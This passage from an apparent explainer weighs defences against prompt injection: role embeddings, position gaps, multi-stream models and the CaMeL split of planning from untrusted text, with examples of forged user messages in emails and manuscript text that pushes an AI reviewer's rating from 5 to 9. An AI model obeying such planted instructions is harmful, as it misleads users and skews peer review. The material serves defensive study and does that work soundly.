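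Role embeddings, also called segment embeddings, add a role vector to every token as it enters the model:

input vector = token vector + role vector

The software chooses the role vector based on where the message actually came from. If the moss manuscript arrives through a tool, all of its tokens get the tool vector, including any that spell out a user marker. Because every token has the role attached, the model doesn't have to track it from a marker at the start of the message.

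Position gaps mark the boundary between messages by skipping some of the position numbers assigned to tokens. With a gap of 500, a message that ends at position 120 is followed by one that starts at 621. A forged boundary inside a message creates no gap, so the token after position 900 is at 901. Wang and colleagues tested a gap between the system and user messages, with mixed results. That gap would not separate a referee's request from a manuscript pasted below it in the same message.

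The third design, used in *Multi-stream LLMs* (Su et al., 2026), gives each role its own stream of tokens instead of joining all the messages into one. The model can then receive each token's role directly during training.

None of these designs lets an attacker change the true role by writing text, but the model may ignore the role it receives. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues observed that papers on all three designs reported better resistance to prompt injection but had not tested forged special tokens. This omission matters because a forged conversation contains several strong cues about who is speaking, and these contradict the role vector. Resistance to a plain injected command doesn't show whether the model would follow those cues or the role vector.

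A role vector might not stop forged conversations, even though text can't produce one. On a correctly configured server, text can't produce reserved markers either, yet forged conversations still fooled the commercial models that Edelman and colleagues tried. A model could learn to ignore a role vector too, because the vector would rarely disagree with the other cues in ordinary conversations. Training would need examples in which the vector is right and the other cues are misleading. It would also need several kinds of forgery, since training against one kind gave Qwen3.5-27B little protection from another.

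### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be deceived and restrict what happens next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this by dividing an agent's work between two models and an ordinary program:

1. The first model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the necessary tool calls.
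2. The second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the time of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. The email contains a forged user message asking for private files. The first model plans the task without reading the email, so the forgery can't add a step. Even if the forgery completely fools the second model, that model can only return a wrong time. If the task were to send a file to an address given in the email, the attacker could supply a false address, so the interpreter would need a rule against sending private files to addresses from untrusted text.

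Text inside the content can still imitate a boundary, but much less depends on whether the model treats it as real. The system is also less flexible, since a user who says "do whatever this email asks" gives the first model almost nothing to plan with. Someone also has to write sensible rules, and if these require approval too often, users will soon approve actions carelessly. Chen and colleagues regard restrictions on actions as an addition to training, since each can cover some failures of the other.

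This approach suits agents because their most harmful actions are often recognisable from outside. A payment to a stranger or a file sent to an unknown server can break a rule regardless of the model's reasoning. A reviewing model's harmful output, however, looks like its proper output. Suppose the plan is to read the moss manuscript and return a rating from 1 to 10. An injected instruction that raises the rating from 5 to 9 adds no step and breaks no rule, because 9 is a permitted answer. Tracking where the value came from doesn't help either, since a legitimate rating also depends on the manuscript.

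Commercial models show a similar difference between actions and text. In the tests reported with Meta-SecAlign, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, where the injected requests are only for harmless extra words in the answer, at least one of the six attacks worked in 52.6% of cases on GPT-5 and 74.6% on Gemini 3 Pro. A demand for a high mark is easier to recognise as improper than those requests, and the Wharton study found that leading models mostly resisted it. But a manuscript can also contain a request that sounds reasonable, such as one for more attention to its strengths, and restricting a model's tools would not stop it from complying.

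A conference can still limit the damage. It can give the reviewing model no tools and start a new conversation for each paper, so one author's text can't affect another's review. It can also ask for comments without a score, as AAAI did, and leave the decision to people. The comments may still be biased, and that can bias the decisions of people who rely on them.
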